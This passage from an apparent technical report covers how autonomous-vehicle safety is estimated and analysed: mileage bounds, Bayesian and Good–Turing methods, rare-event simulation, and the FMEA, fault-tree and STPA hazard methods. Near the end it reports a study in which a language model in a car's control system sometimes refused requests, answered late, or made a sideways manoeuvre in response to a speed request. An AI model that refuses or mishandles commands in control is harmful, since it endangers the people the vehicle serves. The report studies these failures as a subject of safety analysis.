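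Trials can also depend on one another. Every car in a fleet runs the same software and may meet the same storm on the same night, so driving a thousand cars through one dry month samples only one month of weather. For a city-wide power cut, the relevant trial is a year in a city. If five cities go one year without a power cut, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.6 per city per year. Whether the fleet drives 50 million or 500 million miles in those cities that year, the extra driving would not tighten that bound or show how the cars behave during a power cut.

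### Starting from a stated belief

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about the car before it drives. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Littlewood, Strigini and others developed, lets engineers use that knowledge without claiming to know more than they do. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

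An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one. The conservative version, in its simplest form, requires the engineer to state only a confidence c that the rate is no higher than some strict target q. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

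Suppose the engineer wants to show that the rate is below p, which is higher than q. In the worst prior, the probability c sits exactly at q, because that is the acceptable rate least likely to produce a clean record. The remaining 1 − c sits just above p, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce one. After n miles without a failure, the engineer's confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

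c·e^(−qn) / (c·e^(−qn) + (1 − c)·e^(−pn))

Let p be the death rate for human driving, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let q be a tenth of p. The distance the car needs to drive depends heavily on the initial belief.

| Prior confidence that the car is at least ten times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is safer than people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
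| 90% | 76 million |

The method requires about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles when the engineer has strong prior evidence, but more than 275 million when that evidence is weak.

The prior must come from evidence other than the miles in the calculation, or the engineer counts the same evidence twice. In practice it would come from proofs, hazard analysis and simulation. To be 90% confident that a car is ten times safer than human drivers, an engineer must therefore be confident that the models behind them omitted no important cause of death. Littlewood and Strigini's doubt about prior evidence applies here too. The method still assumes that conditions stay the same and that trials are independent.

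A single death also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. This happens because a prior that agrees with the engineer's statement may put all of c on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. To prevent this, the engineer must also state and defend the lowest failure rate that the technology could plausibly achieve.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

None of these calculations distinguishes a familiar failure from a new one. The Good–Turing estimate does. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

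(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If a company has logged 1,000 incidents and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, the next incident has about a 6% chance of being a kind not yet in the log. This is because an incident picked at random from the log has a 6% chance of having no match among the other 999, and the chance is nearly the same for a new incident compared with all 1,000.

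If the fleet has one incident every 100,000 miles, it will at first have a new kind of incident about once every 1.7 million miles. This gives a rate for unanticipated failures without describing any of them. The rate is approximate, since another log of the same length might easily contain 45 or 75 such incidents instead of 60.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. If engineers file every late stop under "braking", they will have few unique incidents and a reassuring estimate, but they will have many if they separate late stops by weather, road and obstacle. The crash types in Waymo's and Jang's comparisons would not help much, because they describe how the vehicles collided rather than why, so a crash with a new cause can still look like an ordinary rear-end collision.

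Like the failure-free bound, the estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. Repairs violate that assumption. If engineers fix each kind of failure as soon as it appears, it never appears twice, and the log fills with unique incidents however few kinds remain. The estimate also leaves out severity, so a 6% chance that the next incident is new could be a 6% chance of a scraped bumper or of a death.

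### Why repairs may lower the rate slowly

Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) explains that it may not be enough for a company to repair each failure after it happens, because there may be a great many kinds of failure, each extremely rare, that together make up much of the total. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

Two hypothetical cars each fail once per million miles. They drive 50 million miles, and engineers permanently fix each kind of failure the first time they see it.

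| | Few kinds of failure | Many kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Kinds repaired after 50 million miles | Almost all | About 50 |
| Failure rate afterwards | One per 148 million miles | One per 1.005 million miles |

The second car's engineers have made about 50 successful repairs and reduced its failure rate by half a percent. They would have to continue for almost seven billion miles to halve the rate. The two cars had the same failure rate at the start, so counting failures could not have shown a difference between them.

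Good–Turing estimation can tell these cases apart if the log dates from before the repairs. Over 50 million miles, the second car would have about 50 incidents, nearly all of them unique, so the estimated probability that the next incident is of a new kind would be close to 100%. In the log of 1,000 incidents, that estimate was 6%, so perfectly repairing every kind already seen would prevent about 94% of future incidents. Koopman's argument would then apply only to the remaining 6%, which might still matter if rare situations are also the ones in which people die.

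His argument assumes that each repair fixes one kind of failure, but some fix many. If engineers make a car keep track of people its sensors can no longer detect, this should help whether a van, a police car or a crowd blocked the view. Repairs can also introduce failures, so the number of kinds of failure may not fall. One way to avoid waiting for rare failures on the road is to search for them in simulation, using sampling methods that need far fewer trials.

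## Can simulation find rare failures and estimate how likely they are?

A simulated collision shows that a car can fail in the simulator, but estimating how often it will fail also requires knowing how often each gust, sensor error or careless driver occurs. Some search methods find failures quickly without estimating their probability, and the high share of failures among their simulated runs is easily mistaken for a high failure rate.

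The simplest way to estimate a probability is plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation. Engineers draw disturbances at random, each as likely as it is in real operation, run the simulator and count the failures. Suppose a system faces a single disturbance, such as an error in a measured distance, that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the system fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 4, the failure probability P is 0.0000317, or about one in 31,600.

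After N runs, the estimate has a relative error of about 1/√(NP), where P is the probability of failure. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100/P runs, or 3.2 million here. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain sampling takes billions of runs when the probability is one in a billion.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers make failures common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. If f(x) is the natural probability density of a disturbance x, the method has four steps:

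1. Choose another density, g(x), that produces dangerous disturbances much more often.
2. Draw N disturbances from g and simulate each one.
3. Give each failed run the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and give every other run zero.
4. Average the results over all N runs.

As a formula, with I(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

P ≈ (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

If importance sampling simulates a disturbance a thousand times more often than it would actually occur, it gives each occurrence a thousandth of the weight, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof.

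In the example, an engineer could keep the standard deviation at 1 but centre the disturbances on 4. About half of the runs then fail, and a disturbance of x has a weight of e^(8 − 4x). The weight is 0.00034 for a disturbance of 4 and 0.000006 for one of 5. The average still comes to 0.0000317, but getting the error down to 10% now takes about 450 runs instead of 3.2 million.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the system also failed below −4, the true probability would double, but disturbances centred on 4 would almost never fall that low. The engineer would therefore get the same estimate as before, with the same apparent precision.

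Dietrich and colleagues protect against this by drawing a fixed share of the runs from the natural distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. They also derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds even if the search missed some failures. However, at 95% confidence, one term in this limit takes about 540,000 runs to shrink to the size of P in the example.

One test of the method simulated a car following another car. A simple model had identified safe starting distances and speeds by assuming that the following car could brake at 8 m/s². When the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s², about 0.8% of the supposedly safe starts ended in a collision. Such a test is useful for measuring how much a false assumption matters. The failures clustered near the edge of the safe set, and importance sampling reached a tight limit on the failure rate much faster than plain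 sampling.

Importance sampling helped less with a simulated quadrotor, which has 12 state variables. The failures were more scattered, and the search did not capture all of them. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure probability, and plain sampling gave 1.43%. The true value was about 1.37%.

Finding failures and estimating their likelihood is even harder for a whole drive, because a new disturbance can occur at every moment, which makes the number of possible sequences enormous. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) proposes choosing each disturbance according to the system's current state. In one test, the method learned to push a tilting object further in the direction it was already leaning.

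### Subset simulation

Subset simulation does not require engineers to know in advance where the failures are. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021) credits the method to Au and Beck, who published it in 2001. They broke one rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary disturbances and score how close each run came to failure, for instance by the smallest gap between two cars.
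2. Keep the 100 runs that came closest, and use the mildest of their scores as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 disturbances until there are 1,000 again, keeping only changes that stay past the threshold and accepting them in proportion to their natural frequency.
4. Repeat with stricter thresholds until a good share of the runs fail.

Each threshold keeps a tenth of the previous group, so the failure probability is a tenth multiplied by itself once per threshold, times the share of failures in the last group. In the example, the thresholds fall at about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 31.7% of the disturbances above 3.72 also exceed 4, which gives

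0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 0.0000317

This method takes about 5,000 runs and leaves an error of at least 20%, because each changed disturbance resembles the one it came from. Plain sampling would need about 790,000 runs for a 20% error. Well-targeted importance sampling does better than this method.

According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), subset simulation needs only a model that turns inputs into outputs. In practice it also needs a score that worsens gradually as the system approaches failure. If the failure is late braking, the distance between the stopped car and the pedestrian is such a score, because a car that brakes slightly later stops slightly closer. The score may not worsen gradually if the car's neural network misses people in one unusual coat. The car stops comfortably for people in any other coat,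 so those scores don't guide the search towards the dangerous one.

For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues presented 17 research papers on testing to 21 practitioners at an automotive company. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables were a major limitation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the program chooses a disturbance at each time step. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the system respond, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.

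The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so more likely disturbances get higher rewards. In a typical version, a run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty, which increases with how far the system was from failing. The program therefore learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

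In the example with one disturbance, AST would converge on a value just above 4. An engineer could centre importance sampling there, but could not tell from this result how likely a disturbance above 4 is or whether the system also fails below −4.

AST has helped improve and certify a real system, ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. Researchers applied AST to a prototype and found several categories of near mid-air collision, which they reported to the designers, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), and their results became part of the certification case.

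Aviation had unusually good data for such a search. Katz and colleagues explain that researchers built the models of aircraft encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The developers also flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to update and validate their simulations. Even so, a further nine months of ordinary flights showed that the alerts and the tracking software needed changes.

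Researchers later adapted AST for cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep neural networks in the search and found failures that were more likely to occur, but called for more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians. In 2023, Feng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to test driverless cars faster. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues write in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that such methods often need a lot of data or many simulations.

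### When the model fits ordinary data but not the tail

The 450 runs give the failure probability to within about 10% if real disturbances follow the assumed distribution. The table shows what happens if they do not.

| Real disturbances | Within 2 of the mean | Failure probability | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 (the model) | 95.4% | 1 in 31,600 | 1 |
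| Normal, standard deviation 1.2 | 90.4% | 1 in 2,330 | 13.5 times |
| Heavier tail, standard deviation 1 | 95.1% | 1 in 560 | 56 times |

With a standard deviation of 1.2, the share of disturbances within 2 of the mean falls only from about 95% to 90%, but failures become more than 13 times as common. The last row uses a bell-shaped distribution with more extreme values (Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1). It is almost indistinguishable from the model in everyday data. Among 200 recorded disturbances, we would expect about ten to be further than 2 from the mean, compared with about nine under the model. With a standard deviation of 1.2, we would expect 19, and a careful engineer would probably notice the difference.

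This illustrates the second form of the claim, that models predict failures less accurately than normal behaviour. The model includes the disturbance and the failure it causes, and it describes ordinary disturbances well, but it underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 56.

An engineer can at least check how much the estimate depends on the assumed distribution. Changing the distribution changes the weights but not the simulation outcomes, so the engineer can reuse the same 450 runs to calculate the result for a standard deviation of 1.2. The engineer still has to decide which alternative distributions are plausible.

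Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied this problem for failures that occur when the sum of many random inputs exceeds a limit. They removed the top 0.1% of each input's distribution, as if nobody had ever recorded such extreme values, and estimated failures with a true probability of about one in 100,000. When the inputs had very heavy tails, the estimates missed almost the entire failure probability, because such failures usually come from a single huge value of the kind they had removed. The error was much smaller for normally distributed inputs, whose light tails mean that failures usually come from many moderately large values adding up.

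Huang and colleagues calculated error bars by repeatedly resampling the data, but in heavy-tailed cases these error bars greatly understated the uncertainty. They concluded that the most dependable remedy in such cases is to collect many more than 1/P observations, where P is the failure probability. For a failure probability of one in 100,000, that means well over 100,000 observations.

Simulation therefore still requires data, but it can change which data engineers need. For example, they may be able to collect 100,000 sensor errors from ordinary driving without waiting for a crash, although they cannot collect that many examples of city-wide power cuts.

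### A search on a commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tested these search methods on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The team came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, which also supported the work.

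In the simulation, a vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway. At every time step, the researchers added an error to the position where the truck perceived that vehicle. They compared plain sampling with AST and with a method based on a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into examples resembling its training data. To train the network, they repeatedly generated error sequences, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together and retrained it on those. The table shows the results after training.

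| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The commercial planner was much harder to make collide than a simple academic driving model, which collided in 40.1% of the plain runs. By the failure-free bound, 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the planner's collision rate under this noise was below about 0.15%. Warner and colleagues did not use the searches' hit rates, 94.6% and 3.1%, to estimate how often the truck would collide.

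AST had a higher hit rate, but nearly all its collisions followed a similar pattern. The diffusion model's collisions were more varied and required more likely errors. Engineers who judged the methods by the number of collisions would prefer AST, but they might then fix one weakness and leave the others. Some of the errors in AST's sequences were unnecessary. An error to the left made the truck collide, but AST also added errors to the right before impact.

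Not every collision reveals a defect in the planner. Warner and colleagues classified four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough to prevent them. They attributed the other five to the planner.

The simulated sensor noise is based on an accuracy requirement rather than on measured errors from real sensors. The argument for this is that any sensor meeting the requirement should perform at least as well. This is reasonable for the size of an error at one moment, but less so for how long an error lasts, because the noise model draws a new error at every step. The probability of an error of more than one standard deviation to the left is about 16%. If errors are independent, the probability of twenty in a row is about one in 10 quadrillion, but one misaligned sensor could cause all twenty.

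The noise also changed only the other vehicle's perceived position and never hid the vehicle, so the search could not produce a missed detection like Apollo's at GoMentum Station. Warner and colleagues did not study the gap between simulation and reality, so nobody yet knows how many of these collisions a real truck would have.

### How much of the failure range does a search find?

Wang and colleagues checked diffusion models against a very large number of plain simulations. In their simulator, a driverless car crossed a four-way junction using noisy measurements of another car's position and speed. The other car approached from one of four roads, and the researchers trained a separate model for each road. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on coverage, meaning how much of the variety among the plain simulations' failures it reproduced.

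| Other car's road | Plain simulations | Failure rate, plain | Failure rate, diffusion model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| North | 2.5 million | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 |
| West | 50 million | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 11 million | 0.0092% | 1.6% | 0.78 |

For the south road, plain sampling found 1,028 failures in 707.2 million runs. The diffusion model, after about 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, produced failures almost 150,000 times as often. For the north road, the gain was only about sixfold. For the west road, the gain was more than 400-fold but coverage was low, which shows that a search can produce failures far more often and still miss much of their variety.

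Wang and colleagues measured how closely the generated failures resemble other failures in the same simulator, and they had chosen the noise level to produce a reasonable number of collisions. Their test is useful for checking whether the diffusion model learned the simulator's failures, but it provides no evidence about a real junction, even though they call the generated failures realistic.

The comparison took three weeks of plain simulation on a computer cluster, which is the work the diffusion model is supposed to save. Nobody could calculate coverage this way for failures too rare to find by plain sampling.

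### Are generated scenes realistic?

Newer generators, sometimes called learned world models, produce whole traffic scenes instead of sensor errors. Song and colleagues describe several from 2025. *SafeMVDrive* picks the most dangerous vehicle in a recorded scene, generates a path that leads to a collision or near-collision, and renders the result as video from several cameras. *Driving in Corner Case* generates hostile but plausible traffic and renders it as realistic images. *CADiffusion* alters road images to confuse lane detection while preserving the shape of the road.

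Such tools could produce scenes that no engineer would have thought to write down, which would weaken the first form of the claim but not refute it. The generators learn from recorded driving, so they can combine a familiar van, cyclist and junction in a new way but have little basis for depicting something absent from their data.

For a simulated failure to be realistic, the images must be realistic, the vehicles must move as real ones would, and the driving software must respond to the images as it would to a real camera. The model car's end-to-end system responded differently to simulated and real camera images.

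Researchers can check the vehicles' movements by comparing them with recorded traffic. One method in the review, *OSG*, searches for dangerous scenes and uses a model trained on real data to score how natural they look. This removes absurd manoeuvres, but the training data contain few extreme ones. The model may therefore reject a strange manoeuvre that people occasionally make, and its estimates are likely to be least accurate for the rarest manoeuvres, where accuracy matters most.

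The practitioners liked methods based on real traffic data but questioned the realism of several others. For example, they doubted that a camera would record anything like tiny changes to individual pixels. But they recognised one artificial failure, in which researchers designed a pattern for a pedestrian's shirt to mislead a car's perception software, because they had seen clothing colours cause real software to miss people partly or completely. This is encouraging evidence that a search can find a real type of failure, although it comes from one company's experience and does not show that this particular pattern would work.

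Staging a sample of generated failures on a track and counting how many recur would provide stronger evidence. Fremont and colleagues did this with their simulated cases, but Song and colleagues report no such test of the generators. The practitioners know that the question is open. Five of them rated 12 testing problems, and the credibility of simulators, including those based on diffusion models, ranked third, with 4.2 out of 5.

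### Correcting a simulation with paired runs

If engineers can run some situations both in reality and in simulation, they can use the differences to correct a larger set of simulations. Suppose the real car fails 10 times in 100 paired runs and the simulated car fails 8 times. The simulator underestimates the failure rate by 2 percentage points on average. If the simulated car fails in 12% of another 10,000 runs, the corrected estimate is 14%.

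Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more flexible version. Let F be the real result and G the simulated result, with n paired runs and k runs in simulation alone. The estimate is

(average of F − βG over the n pairs) + (average of βG over the k simulations)

The simple correction above sets β to 1. Luo and colleagues choose β according to how closely the two results vary together, so a poor simulator has little influence. Compared with using the n real runs alone, the best β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

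1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The correction is therefore valuable when the simulator reliably distinguishes good runs from bad ones, even if all its values are too high or too low.

They tested this on real driving at intersections, with 138 paired runs and 781 additional simulations. The correlation between real and simulated values of the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995, and the 138 pairs gave as precise an average as 807 real runs alone would have. However, the simulator reconstructed recorded drives and ran the same driving software, which probably made such close agreement easier to achieve. With a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07, and the correction reduced the variance by just 0.3%. A learned adjustment raised the correlation to 0.62,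 after which 145 pairs could match the precision of 200 real runs.

The method is hard to apply to rare failures. If one real run in 1,000 fails, there is an 87% chance that 138 pairs include no real failure. Every F is then zero, so the best estimate of β is also zero, and the corrected failure rate is zero whatever the simulator predicted.

More pairs would not help much with a simulator like the one for the rover, which caught 67% of real failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs. When one run in 1,000 fails, these rates imply a correlation of about 0.065, so the correction could reduce the variance by only about 0.4%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate averages, not extremes. They suggest deliberately choosing dangerous situations and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling, but leave this for future work.

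The correction also assumes that both sets of runs come from the conditions the car will meet. Suppose all the runs were on dry roads and correctly show a failure rate of 1%. If 5% of future runs are on ice and a fifth of those fail, the true rate is 1.95%. Another thousand dry pairs would only make the 1% estimate more precise. Adding ice only to the simulator would bring those failures into the estimate, but the correction would still come from dry roads, and the engineers would have no evidence that it was right for ice.

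## How does failure-mode analysis find failures in advance?

A search in simulation covers only the kinds of disturbance that engineers have put into the simulator, so somebody first has to list what might go wrong. Engineers have systematic methods for this, which they can apply before a car exists. Three widely used ones, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), produce different lists for the same car.

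### Starting from the parts

In FMEA, engineers take one component at a time, ask how it could fail, and trace the effects up to the whole vehicle. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the next. For example, a corroded valve weakens one brake, and weak braking is then a failure mode of the car.

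The engineers score each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, often from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that the planned checks are likely to miss the problem. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number. The three rows below show invented scores for the car that must stop for a pedestrian.

| Part and failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection | Risk priority number |
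|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake valve sticks | Corrosion | The car brakes too weakly and kills the pedestrian | 10 × 2 × 7 | 140 |
| Laser scanner reports objects that are not there | Worn cover | The car slows down for nothing | 4 × 6 × 6 | 144 |
| Camera sends no image | Broken cable | The car pulls over and waits for help | 5 × 3 × 1 | 15 |

An engineer who works down the list from the highest number will deal with the nuisance before the fatal failure. Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, but they are only rankings, so a severity of 10 is not two and a half times as bad as a 4. Small changes of opinion also have large effects. If a colleague scored the valve's occurrence as 3 instead of 2, its number would rise from 140 to 210.

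Sulaman and colleagues found the same problem when they analysed an automatic braking system using five-point scales. An attack that impersonated one of the car's sensors got the maximum severity score, but its overall score was only 15 because the analyst thought it very unlikely. The highest overall score in the analysis was 80. Sulaman and colleagues called the attack's overall score misleading in this case.

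In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" in their joint FMEA handbook. Engineers look up the three scores in a table that gives severity the most weight and assigns a high, medium or low priority. The sticking valve gets a high priority and the false objects get a medium one. The table corrects the ranking, but engineers still have to guess how often a new part will fail.

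### Starting from the harm

In FMEA, analysts consider one failure at a time, so they can miss combinations. The row for a camera that misses a person may list the laser scanner as the safeguard, and the scanner's row may list the camera, so neither row covers the case where both miss the person.

Fault trees are designed to find such combinations. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trace them to Bell Laboratories, which developed them in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile system. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". A small tree for the car might look like this:

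- The car does not stop for the pedestrian if any of these happens:
  - the brakes deliver too little force, **or**
  - the planner knows about the person but does not order the car to brake, **or**
  - neither sensor reports the person, which requires that:
    - the camera misses the person, **and**
    - the laser scanner misses the person.

The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the event. This tree has three: the brakes alone, the planner alone, and the two sensors together.

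Analysts can also use a fault tree to calculate the probability of a failure. Suppose the brakes and the planner each fail in one encounter in ten million, and each sensor misses one person in a thousand. If the sensors fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million encounters, and the car fails to stop about 1.2 times in a million. But if fog blinds both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails to stop about 101 times in a million, or about 84 times as often. The calculation includes the fog only if the analyst has thought of it and added a branch for it.

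### Harm with no broken part

Engineers can use both methods to look for bad designs as well as broken parts, but neither strongly prompts them to consider the design. Nancy Leveson developed STPA to cover accidents in which every component works as designed. An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system command which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to the command to brake and gives causes that involve no broken part.

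| How the command is unsafe | What happens | A cause with no broken part |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The car drives into the person | The software assumes that an unidentified object will stay where it is |
| It comes when braking is dangerous | The car brakes hard for a shadow, and a truck hits it from behind | The planner does not consider traffic behind the car |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts to brake too close to the person | The detector's specified range is too short for the car's speed |
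| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases its brakes before it has stopped | A light touch on the pedal counts as the driver taking over |

The first cause resembles Uber's crash in Tempe, where the software treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. The last comes from the system that Sulaman and colleagues analysed. When a driver intervenes during automatic braking, that system switches off collision avoidance for that emergency. If it counted a light touch as an intervention, a driver who tried to help could weaken the braking.

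The late command shows how STPA can lead to a requirement. Suppose the detector reports people at 15 m in the dark, as specified, but the car is travelling at 43 km/h and needs 18 m to stop, as calculated earlier. No part has failed, so an engineer would have nothing to enter in an FMEA table. With STPA, the engineer must explain how the command could come too late, and can then work out that the car has to stay below about 39 km/h in the dark.

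STPA also has gaps. It produces no probabilities, so an engineer cannot use it to decide which of two hazards to fix first. The analyst works from commands rather than parts, so a corroded valve may appear only as "the brakes do not respond", without the detail a mechanic needs.

### Which method finds more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the three methods in an experiment with three groups of seven engineering students. Each group analysed a train-door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each system. The students had two hours of training in each method beforehand. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups wrote and sorted them by type.

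| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in how much the groups found were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner concluded that STPA was the most thorough method and the least efficient, because it took longest. But the students wrote about 10% more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA, and about 45% more than with fault trees.

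The researchers call the first column "recall", which usually means the share found of everything there is to find. Here the three figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of what the students wrote and don't show how many requirements no group found. The comparison also rests on only three group reports per method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues looked at the overlap between methods instead. One of them had already analysed the automatic braking system with STPA and found 22 hazards. A second, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and found 21. After merging entries that described the same hazard, they had 30 distinct hazards. Eleven appeared in both lists, 11 only in the STPA list and 8 only in the FMEA list. (Their diagram shows 13 shared hazards, because two STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries.)

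Each analyst missed significant hazards that the other found. The STPA analyst missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA. The FMEA analyst missed three hazards in which the car braked for no reason, a type of hazard that STPA prompts analysts to look for.

STPA's supposed advantage in finding interactions between parts was small. Only about two of the 11 hazards found by STPA alone came from such interactions, and neither analyst found any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results overall. They note that STPA's developers had taken part in earlier comparisons that favoured it. In their own study, only one person used each method, so some of the differences in results may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

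Using more than one method is sensible. With FMEA alone, Sulaman and colleagues would have missed 11 of the 30 known hazards, and with STPA alone they would have missed 8. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) also considers using more than one method for automatic emergency braking.

### Parts that fail only on some inputs

A learned pedestrian detector fits poorly into an FMEA table. A valve sticks because it has physically changed, for example by corroding, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. A detector can find one person and then miss a man in a grey coat at dusk without having changed, because the failure depends on the input. "Misses a person" is too broad for a useful row, but splitting it by clothing, light, posture and background could add rows indefinitely. The occurrence score would also change with where and when the car drives.

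*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from the University of York that supplements the older ones. It has eight phases, from defining where the system will operate to checking that it meets its safety requirements. Engineers look for hazards in one scenario at a time because they consider the whole environment too complex to analyse at once. In a later phase, they work upwards from component failures, as in FMEA, but also include wrong labels and missed objects. Another phase covers what the system does outside its intended conditions, since it is unrealistic to assume that it will never leave them.

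The York method also separates errors of understanding from errors of decision. One analysis looks for ways the car could misread its surroundings, such as when fog hides a pedestrian. The other assumes that the car understands its surroundings perfectly and looks for decisions that would still be dangerous. The Waymo car that detected floodwater and drove on belongs in the second analysis. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must still worry about whether they have considered enough scenarios.

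Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) provide a more detailed set of questions in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. Their framework is for people who work alongside an autonomous system, but its questions about the machine's output also suit a pedestrian detector.

| Property | Question about the detector |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does it find people in the conditions where the car will drive? |
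| Bias | Does it miss some people, such as wheelchair users, more often than others? |
| Variability | Does it give the same answer if it receives the same image twice? |
| Stability | Can a small change in the image, such as a shadow, change the answer? |
| Uncertainty | Does it report low confidence when the image is poor? |
| Robustness | Does it get worse gradually near the edge of its intended conditions? |

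The full framework has five steps. Engineers draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, mark every point where information passes between them, and apply general failure modes to each of those points. They then adapt the failure modes to the particular system and trace their causes and effects through the diagram.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore it, or may instead follow it without understanding it. Either response could cause harm even though the software and the controller's screen are working. Larwood and colleagues report no measurements of how many failures the framework finds, and they say it is not exhaustive.

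STPA's four questions suit learned components better than FMEA's rows do, because they are about the command rather than the state of the part that issued it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reports experiments with a language model in a car's control system. The model sometimes refused a request, took far too long, or responded to a request about speed with a sideways manoeuvre. In STPA's terms, these are missing, late and unsafe commands. The sample of 30 showed that such failures happen but was too small to estimate how often.

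### Can language models do the analysis?

Hazard analysis is slow and depends on what the analysts know, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to do an STPA of automatic emergency braking and of a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe commands it identified with those in published analyses by human experts.

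With a single request, ChatGPT found some unsafe commands that the experts had not listed but missed some that they had. When the researchers led it through the analysis step by step, it found everything in the experts' lists and more. A third arrangement, in which human experts examined each answer before asking the next question, produced the longest lists. It also took the most time and skill, and its results reflect those experts' work as much as ChatGPT's. The published expert lists may have been easy to beat, since the one for the braking command had only four entries.

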